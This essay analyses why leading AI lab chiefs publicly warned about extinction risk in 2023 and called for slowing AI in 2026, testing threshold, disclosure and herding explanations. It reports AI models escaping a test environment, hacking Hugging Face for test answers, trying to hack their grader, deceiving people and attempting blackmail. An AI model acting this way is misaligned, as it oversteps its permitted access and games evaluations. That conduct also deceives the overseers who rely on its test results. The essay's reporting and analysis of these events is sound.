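| An organiser shows the same cautious group a joint list | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4 | All five |

In the first case, the leader with a threshold of 0 speaks without waiting for anyone. The second leader speaks once one has spoken, the third once two have, and so on. In the second case, the first leader speaks but no one follows, because everyone else is waiting for at least two leaders to speak.

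In the third case, an organiser shows each leader a list of all five names and promises to publish it only if all five agree. Each can now count on four others, which is enough for even the most cautious leader, so they all sign. The leaders' private beliefs are the same in all three cases, but a newspaper would report a lone alarmist in one case and a frightened industry in the other two. Granovetter concluded that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes".

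Thresholds can explain why people act together whatever each of them believes, so the example doesn't show that the real signatories were disclosing hidden beliefs. Suppose the fifth leader isn't worried at all but would hate to be the only one missing from the list. His threshold is also 4, so he also signs.

In practice, the number of other leaders someone waits for before speaking out also depends on the audience. Altman gave investors his "lights out" warning in January 2023 without waiting for another lab, but avoided the subject in front of senators four months later.

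### What speaking alone would have cost

In early 2023 Altman was the first of the three chief executives to warn of extinction. The pause letter followed in March and Hinton's resignation interview on 1 May. All of this was public, so Hassabis and Amodei could see how people reacted before they endorsed anything similar.

A company leader who spoke alone risked ridicule, especially from researchers he wanted to hire. He might also frighten customers, or have to explain why he didn't stop building AI. But Altman's remark in January did no obvious damage to OpenAI, so the risk was probably quite low by then, at least for someone with a very popular product. Google had more to lose, because it was a large public company trying to catch up.

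Several things then made it less risky to speak. ChatGPT had made powerful AI familiar. The pause letter attracted criticism that might otherwise have gone to the next people to speak, and a sentence about global priorities looked moderate beside a demand to stop training. Hinton was so respected that it was hard to dismiss the subject as a worry only outsiders had. Governments were also inviting company leaders to discuss it. The CAIS press release cited a recent poll in which 61 percent of Americans believed AI threatened humanity's future. A campaign group had chosen that poll, but a leader who saw it could reasonably conclude that a warning would now meet less ridicule.

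The chiefs knew each other, so each may well have known that the other two were worried without knowing whether they would say so in public. The joint list put their concern on the public record, which private conversations couldn't do. Connor Leahy, chief executive of the London AI company Conjecture, said the statement showed it was now "common knowledge" that people building AI took its threats seriously, according to ABC News' *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*. Once the statement was out, any signatory could point to the others, as Amodei did when he wrote to the Senate in July.

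### Who said they had been afraid to speak

Max Tegmark, who helped lead the campaign for the pause letter, gave one of the clearest accounts of why people had been reluctant to speak out. In September 2023, in Semafor's *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, he described "a huge amount of pent up anxiety" that people had been afraid to express in case others called them "Luddite scaremongers". He also cited new evidence, saying that three years earlier most experts had thought AI with GPT-4's command of language was decades away.

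Tegmark's account matches Hendrycks's "coming-out" remark and David Krueger's description of a taboo. But all three men organised joint letters, and people who do that tend to think others won't speak without one. They may still be right, because they had talked to many potential signatories, and Shane Legg's stories about job applicants show that the ridicule was real.

There is less evidence from employees. Hinton said he left Google to speak more freely, but he was concerned about the effect on the company, not about ridicule. Lichtenberg reported that after Coxon resigned from Anthropic in 2026, Evan Hubinger, the head of its Alignment Science team, publicly backed him and put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Two other safety researchers at the company supported Coxon's account. This looks like a threshold effect, with one person speaking and others following,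 though all three supporters may have been willing to say so earlier if asked.

Bengio's account suggests a different explanation. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), he tried to explain his own "inner searching" and why top researchers disagreed so strongly about existential risk. In a passage quoted in a linkpost to the essay, he wrote that he had been "wrong and short-sighted" to ignore how people could misuse his research, and that he hadn't paid enough attention to the possibility of losing control of superhuman AI. He told TIME that it was very hard psychologically to realise that his life's work might be catastrophic. The magazine reported that he took all winter and much of the spring to adjust after first using ChatGPT.

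Bengio describes a reluctance to believe something, not a reluctance to say it, so he hadn't been hiding a belief he already held. The new evidence reached him in late 2022, but he took months to accept what it meant. If others took about as long, shared evidence could explain why the warnings came in the spring even though ChatGPT had come out in November.

The leaders' statements give only limited support to the idea that they had been afraid. By his account, Hassabis signed to lend his reputation to a debate that needed it, not to gain protection from other people's reputations. In a 2015 email about a letter on regulation, Altman expected other people, rather than himself, to need safety in numbers.

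### Did old acquaintances need any of this?

Perhaps none of these models is needed to explain the timing. The three chief executives knew each other and had known for years the argument that AI could cause human extinction. When a nonprofit asked them in 2023 to sign a one-sentence statement, they all signed, as people who have agreed for years probably would.

Devenow and Welch (1996) make a similar point about financial markets. Similar behaviour alone isn't evidence of herding, because when many investors buy the same popular shares, they may be copying each other, or the same information may have reached all of them at once.

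This is the best objection to safety in numbers, because it relies almost entirely on facts we can check. Safety in numbers depends on thresholds, which nobody can observe and which a writer could invent to fit any sequence of events. Old agreement also explains why Altman and Legg said nothing stronger in May 2023 than they had years earlier.

However, it doesn't explain why Hassabis was so much more restrained in public than in private before 2023. He may have feared ridicule. He may also have thought extinction unlikely, as he told Nilay Patel in July 2023, and seen no need to bring it up.

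We would know more if someone had asked the same three people to sign the same sentence in 2021. The closest comparison is Hassabis's signature on the Asilomar principles of 2017, but many others signed them too, and the wording committed him to much less.

### What three signatures are worth

If the three leaders agreed because they had long shared the same ideas, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that AI poses a serious risk of extinction, and that an expert is three times as likely to sign a warning if the risk is serious as if it isn't. One signature then triples the odds to 3 to 9, or 25 percent.

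If three experts reach their conclusions independently, their signatures multiply the odds by 3 × 3 × 3, or 27. The odds become 27 to 9, so the outsider should think there is a 75 percent chance that the risk is serious. But if all three rely on the same source, such as one book or one test of GPT-4, the second and third signatures add no evidence. The odds only triple, and the outsider should put the chance at 25 percent.

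If the second and third experts would have copied the first whatever the truth was, the three signatures together only triple the odds. An outsider who sees only three names can't tell whether to multiply the odds by 3 or by 27. If all 350 or so signatures were independent and each tripled the odds, together they would multiply the odds by a 167-digit number, which would be absurd.

For the three chiefs, the right number is in between, and probably closer to 3. Each lab had some evidence of its own, mostly about how capable AI was becoming, but the chiefs' reasons for thinking that very capable AI might kill everyone came largely from the same few writers. Disclosure wouldn't solve this, because people can sincerely hold beliefs they got from the same source.

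### What each explanation predicts

Shared evidence, disclosure and imitation would each leave a somewhat different record.

| | Shared evidence | Disclosure | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | People with early access to the evidence speak first | People with the least to lose speak first | Prominent people speak first, and others follow whatever they know |
| Wording | Speakers cite new facts or shorter forecasts | Speakers repeat in public what they used to say in private | Speakers borrow phrases and mention who else agrees |
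| Abstentions | People who haven't seen the evidence, or who interpret it differently | People who aren't worried, or who still have too much to lose | People whose own colleagues and peers aren't joining in |
| Later reversals | People change their minds when the evidence changes | People go quiet when speaking becomes costly, but keep their beliefs | People follow the group, even without new evidence |

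The order of events in 2023 slightly favours shared evidence as the explanation, since Altman had GPT-4 first and was the first company leader to warn of extinction that year. But he had also been the first to warn in 2015, before GPT-4 existed, so he may simply have been the least worried about what people would think.

The leaders' wording is consistent with both shared evidence and imitation. Hassabis told Patel that the technology was accelerating, as expected if the leaders were responding to the same evidence. Amodei's mention of the other signatories fits imitation better, but people who have good evidence also mention others who agree, particularly when they expect an audience to doubt them. The extinction statement itself doesn't help distinguish the two explanations, because everyone signed the same text.

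Yann LeCun's absence fits all three explanations. He interpreted the evidence differently, he apparently had no private fear to disclose, and nobody else in Meta's leadership was signing. Mustafa Suleyman's case is more informative. He signed in May and by September was calling talk of existential risk a distraction, although nothing had happened in the meantime to suggest AI was safer. That looks more like imitation than shared evidence, but he may only have thought the public debate had gone too far.

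All three explanations predict a cluster of warnings in the first half of 2023, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave people new reasons to worry and also made it less embarrassing to say so. Their predictions differ if AI keeps improving while warnings become unpopular. In that case, leaders who were responding to evidence should warn more, while leaders who would warn only alongside others should go quiet.

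## Did the leaders keep warning after political opinion turned?

Dario Amodei kept warning throughout. Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis mostly sounded more hopeful in 2024 and 2025, but by September 2026 all three were asking for AI to advance more slowly.

The years after politicians became hopeful about AI are the more useful part of the test, because AI kept improving while politicians in Washington lost interest in its dangers. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three weeks later, at an AI summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

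### From licences to "disastrous"

Altman's requests changed the most. In 2023 he asked the Senate for an agency that would license the most capable models. On 8 May 2025 he told a different Senate committee, chaired by Ted Cruz, that requiring government approval before companies release powerful models would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI.

He could have defended both positions, since the licences he proposed would have applied only to models above a capability threshold. But he had told senators in June 2023 that the threshold should cover future models more capable than those already shown to be safe, and by 2025 OpenAI was selling models much stronger than GPT-4. It is hard to name a discovery from those two years that made powerful AI look safer. His change of position fits the political climate and OpenAI's commercial interests better than the evidence.

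Trump's return can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI opposed a binding law before the election. In August 2024 it objected to SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models, and argued that the federal government should make such rules. That same month, Anthropic's Dario Amodei told California's governor that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The two companies took different positions even though they faced the same politics and had seen similar evidence.

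Altman's beliefs may have changed less than his requests. At a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025, where he could easily have talked about productivity instead, he said he was scared that a hostile group might get superintelligence first, that people might lose control of an AI, or that society might come to depend on AI so heavily that it was effectively in charge.

### What the three said around the Paris summit

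On 9 February 2025, the day before the summit opened, Altman published a blog post called *Three Observations*. It was mostly about how quickly AI was getting cheaper and what that would do for the economy, although he expected some limits for AGI safety to be unpopular. Hassabis said in Paris that AGI might be only about five years away and that society needed to prepare for it.

Amodei was the most critical, calling the summit a missed opportunity. He said that by 2026 or 2027 AI might resemble a new country full of highly intelligent people. He wanted governments to pay more attention to the dangers this would bring, although the American government had just said it wanted to discuss something else.

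Hassabis had already taken a balanced view like the one in his Paris remarks in a November 2024 article with James Manyika, the Google executive who had also signed the extinction statement. They wrote that "with enough time and care, human ingenuity will solve" the challenges of AI, and looked forward to a new golden age of discovery, according to Fortune (2024). They added that the company should be "both bold and responsible", nearly the phrase Hassabis had used to explain his signature in 2023. His public tone therefore changed little when political opinion turned, but it had never been very alarming.

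### The call to prohibit superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and controllable and the public strongly supported it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the new statement, but Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not.

This is weak evidence that the three had stopped worrying. None of them had signed the pause letter either, even though warnings were fashionable then. A ban would also have cost their companies far more than a six-month halt.

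At an Axios event in September 2025, Amodei put the chance that things would go "really, really badly" at 25 percent, the top of the range he had given in 2023 for a disaster to civilisation. The two questions weren't identical, so we can't conclude that his fear had grown, but he was evidently still worried after Washington's interest had faded.

In November he told the television programme *60 Minutes* that he was "deeply uncomfortable with these decisions being made by a few companies", Fortune (2025) reported. When the interviewer asked who had elected him and Altman, he answered, "No one. Honestly, no one." He still wanted governments to regulate AI, although the administration was moving away from regulation.

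### Amodei looks back at 2023

In January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay about the dangers of AI. In it he complained that some of the least sensible people had become the most prominent in the debate of 2023 and 2024. He thought they had used language that sounded like religion or science fiction and had demanded extreme action without evidence to justify it. He said a backlash had clearly been inevitable.

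He didn't name the people he meant. He can hardly have meant everyone who warned of extinction, since he had signed the extinction statement himself, but the criticism distanced him somewhat from the campaign he had joined.

He also wrote that by 2025 and 2026, hopes for AI were driving political decisions more than fears of it. He thought this was a mistake, because the technology "doesn't care about what is fashionable" and the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026" than in 2023.

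By then Amodei had evidence that nobody had in 2023. AI companies had seen their models deceive people, attempt blackmail and cheat on tests by hacking the testing software. AI was also writing much of Anthropic's code, so it was helping to build its successors. Amodei thought AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation by itself.

His argument about extinction was fairly moderate. He rejected the claim that training would inevitably make powerful AI seek power and destroy humanity, because he thought it rested on hidden assumptions about how AI models work. For example, it assumes that a model pursues one narrow goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers had found models to be psychologically more complicated. He preferred a simpler argument:

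1. AI models develop many strange behaviours that their developers didn't want.
2. Some of these behaviours will be coherent and persistent, especially as models learn to carry out longer tasks.
3. Some will also be destructive.
4. A model that is intelligent, acts independently and is hard to control could therefore threaten humanity, even if nobody can predict exactly how.

He gave examples of how an AI might decide to exterminate humanity, such as by concluding that it is playing a video game and has to defeat all the other players. This account of how AI could cause extinction was more explicit than anything he had told the Senate in 2023. He published it in an unfavourable political climate, so he is unlikely to have been following the crowd.

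The essay's proposals were much less bold. Amodei called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable", because other companies or authoritarian countries would carry on. He wanted limited rules for now. He wrote that more significant action might become necessary, but that this would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today".

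That sentence makes the rest of 2026 unusually informative, because Amodei had said in advance what would change his mind.

### The summer of 2026

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) traces the new evidence, which came quickly. On 7 April Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in common software for nearly two decades. On 4 June Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's code, and became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a way to pause AI development worldwide.

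Anthropic said that a global slowdown would "likely be a good thing", but that rivals would race ahead if only one company stopped (Pigman, 2026, *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development*). This doesn't quite contradict Amodei's January essay, since a person can think that a slowdown would be desirable but impossible to arrange. But in June the company was asking for the means to arrange one, which Amodei had seemed to consider hopeless five months earlier.

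Hassabis followed on 14 July by proposing a standards body to test the most capable models. It would be modelled on FINRA, an industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government oversight. Labs would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before a company could offer it in the United States. Hassabis wrote in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs "if deemed necessary".

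In October 2023 he had suggested a panel to assess the science of AI for governments. He was now proposing a body that could keep a model off the market. He still trusted human ingenuity to solve the technical problems, as he had in 2024, but "only if we give ourselves the time and space", which he said the field and society weren't doing.

In the proposal, Hassabis wrote about cyberattacks, nuclear and biological threats, and the need to keep control of AI systems that improve themselves. He didn't mention extinction or existential risk. In an interview about the proposal, he called the cyber risks "warning shots".

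Before he published, Hassabis had also spent months briefing the Trump administration, other lab leaders and European officials, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea afterwards, according to Peers in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*. His July statement therefore can't count as independent. The briefings don't show that he was afraid to speak alone, because building support first is sensible for anyone who wants a policy to succeed.

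### Altman and the escaped agents

Altman changed his tone after an accident at his own company. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Hugging Face detected and contained the attack by itself, days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

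In 2023, Altman urged senators to require tests for whether a model could escape. Three years later, a model did something close to escaping without anyone asking it to.

He called it "the first security incident that I have felt very viscerally", and OpenAI stopped training the more advanced of the two models, according to Semafor. He also said on a podcast that developers might have to slow down to give society time to protect itself.

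A week after the disclosure, employees of the frontier labs published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. More than 1,200 people had signed by the second day. Nolan names Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories, but not Altman or Hassabis.

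Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. In its own statement, which the blogger thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the company said that "at some point in the future" AI might speed up its own development so much that the world would need to pace it. This was very different from calling prior approval disastrous, though it still left the slowdown for later.

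The hacking incident clearly affected the response to the letter, but it probably didn't inspire the letter itself. Anthropic had argued in June that the world lacked tools to pace AI deliberately, and the letter's wording was very similar. The letter may also have taken more than a week to organise. Nearly a quarter of the first day's signatories, 267 out of 1,134, withheld their names, so some people inside the labs evidently still saw a risk in speaking openly.

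Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed, as Meta's leaders had in 2023. He was surprised that the discussion was "so filled with doom" and argued that superintelligence shouldn't belong to only a few institutions. This time, though, his chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, disagreed with him.

### Six days in September

The call for an actual slowdown started with people below the chief executives. On Sunday 6 September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had made its AI safe enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". On Tuesday the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, accusing both companies of gambling with people's lives. That day the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that "we can't pause" because China wouldn't. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports all three remarks.

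Coxon directly supported the idea that leaders hide their fears. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers chose their words "to sound sensible" in the press but that he heard the same people "express fear privately", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He didn't name them, so the remark may not apply to Amodei.

Coxon's warning was also costly. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left Anthropic two months before he would have received any of his shares, and pointed out that he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's value. None of the company leaders gave up anything comparable when they signed the extinction statement.

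On 12 September Amodei wrote that AI companies "must slow the pace" at which they made their models more capable. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for his change of mind. First, AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a devoted group, sacrificing themselves for its success and trying to hack the system that graded them. He worried that in 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the whole internet.

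His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company lets outside evaluators work inside it, with access like an employee's, to check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this straight away.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may progress. Governments would have to help, because some agreements between competitors could be illegal.
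3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, and find ways to check that everybody keeps to it.

Amodei also explained that he hadn't supported a pause earlier because it had "made little sense" in 2023, when models couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought extra time would be useful by 2026 because researchers could learn a great deal from the models themselves.

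Together with his signature on the extinction statement, this suggests that he thought the evidence of spring 2023 justified concern but not a slowdown.

Within hours, Elon Musk backed Dario Amodei's call to slow down. Altman posted the same day that "we need to pace the frontier". He said this had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks and that the company would let in evaluators too (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Hassabis also wrote that he agreed that a slower pace was needed (Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*).

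For the second time in just over three years, all three had endorsed a joint position on the same day. This time Amodei published first and the others followed in public, so no organiser had to set the date.

Altman and Hassabis were probably ready to agree before they read the essay, although it looks as if they were waiting for someone else to act first. Altman had been talking about pacing since July, and Hassabis had already proposed a body that could coordinate a slowdown. Coxon's resignation four days earlier had drawn enormous attention, and Amodei may himself have been responding to it, although he didn't mention it in either of his two stated reasons.

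### The two waves compared

| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New evidence | Mostly about abilities, such as GPT-4's exam results | Also about behaviour, such as agents escaping a test and hacking companies |
| First company leader to speak | Altman, in January | Amodei, in January |
| Time between statements | Six days from the Downing Street text to the extinction statement | About three months from Anthropic's June call to the September agreement, then hours between the replies |
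| What all three endorsed | Making the risk of extinction a global priority | A slower pace of AI development |
| Specific requests | None in the statement; licences and tests elsewhere | Evaluators inside the labs, a standards body, agreed limits on progress |
| Cost to the chiefs | Very little | Outside scrutiny, and slower progress if the others agreed |

The warnings became more specific, but not more extreme, as AI improved. In 2023 the three men signed a sentence about extinction that didn't require them to do anything. In 2026 they agreed to something that could slow their companies down, and mostly described dangers less severe than extinction. Coxon and his former colleague Evan Hubinger were the ones who said outright that AI could kill everyone.

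A response to evidence would look roughly like this. People can agree only on how bad the worst case would be when a danger is far off and vague, but they can discuss how to prevent another attack once AI agents have hacked a company. The milder language would also suit someone who wanted politicians to listen, though, and Amodei had said in January that he wanted to avoid the kind of talk that caused the backlash.

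The evidence was also easier for outsiders to check in 2026. The most worrying findings in 2023 were in Anthropic's biology study, which the public couldn't read. The 2026 attack was on another company, which had noticed the intrusion itself and reported it to the police.

### Did the chiefs pay a price?

Amodei drew some political criticism in August, when the investor David Sacks, who had been Trump's adviser on AI, accused him of wanting something like a motor vehicle office for AI. Amodei made a rare post on X to defend how Anthropic talked about risk. Kahn (2026), the journalist who had asked Amodei in Utah three years earlier about existential risk, covered the dispute.

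But warning had not visibly hurt Anthropic's business. Amodei wrote in January that many people had told him to stop criticising government policy, and that the company's value had risen more than sixfold in the year it had been criticising it. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that by September Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf was willing to grant that Amodei's concern was sincere, but didn't think the industry should police itself.

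If all the companies slow down together, the one in the lead loses less than its competitors. Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", so by his own account the plan shouldn't hurt Anthropic's business much. Anthropic adopted the part of the plan about letting in evaluators on its own, but not the slowdown.

OpenAI's behaviour raises a similar doubt. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, said that technology companies often say one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat compulsory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. Within days, Altman volunteered to let outside evaluators into the company. Unlike a compulsory audit, a voluntary arrangement lets the company withdraw. OpenAI's conduct here resembles its conduct over the European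 law in 2023.

The labs had another reason to want new rules. In June the US government had frozen Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order, and the company had spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure to follow. OpenAI then agreed to restrict its own next model at launch to avoid a similar order. A chief executive who cared only about profits might have preferred a standards body with published tests to this kind of intervention.

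### Too many things changed at once

The political climate of 2026 was also much less hostile to warnings than Bessent's remark suggests. Lichtenberg noted that polls showed public opinion had turned against new data centres in February and March, months before Anthropic called for a pause mechanism. By September, 64 percent of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building them rapidly wasn't a good thing. Ted Cruz, who had chaired the hearing where Altman called prior approval disastrous, said after Coxon's resignation that the risk was "scary as hell".

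Opposition to data centres is largely about electricity bills rather than fear of extinction. But it showed that criticising the speed of the AI industry had become popular, and a leader who followed public opinion would have changed course at about the time Altman did.

The administration was also divided. It resisted regulation in public, but Axios reported that officials privately admitted they couldn't leave AI alone entirely. They had reached that view partly because of what Mythos could do. The evidence was therefore changing the politics, so we can't treat the two as separate influences on the company leaders.

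According to Parekh's *AI: Pacing 2.0* (2026), Amodei outlined a law in November that would include a "speed limit" on AI improving itself, and Anthropic was already applying a 14-day version internally. The Democrats had just won both houses of Congress, which might make such a law easier to pass, but his proposals still met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic", wrote Terry in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026). In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argued that the size of the risk depends on the choices of developers and governments rather than being a fixed probability of disaster.

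The quieter years are easier to interpret because the evidence and the politics were moving in opposite directions. Amodei's record from that period is consistent with him responding to the evidence. Altman's fits the political climate better, at least in what he asked politicians to do, and Hassabis's changed too little to favour either explanation. But three people are a very small sample, and each had a company whose interests were changing. Amodei had built Anthropic's reputation on safety, so going quiet in 2025 might have hurt him more than it would have hurt Altman.

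His change of mind in 2026 is a little harder to dismiss, because in January he had named the kind of evidence that would justify stronger action. The attack on Hugging Face was concrete, and nobody had staged it to support his argument. But in June, before the attack became public, Anthropic had already called for a way to pause AI. And in January, when he still thought slowing down was impossible, he had already described AI's growing role in building its successors, which was the first of the two reasons he gave in September.
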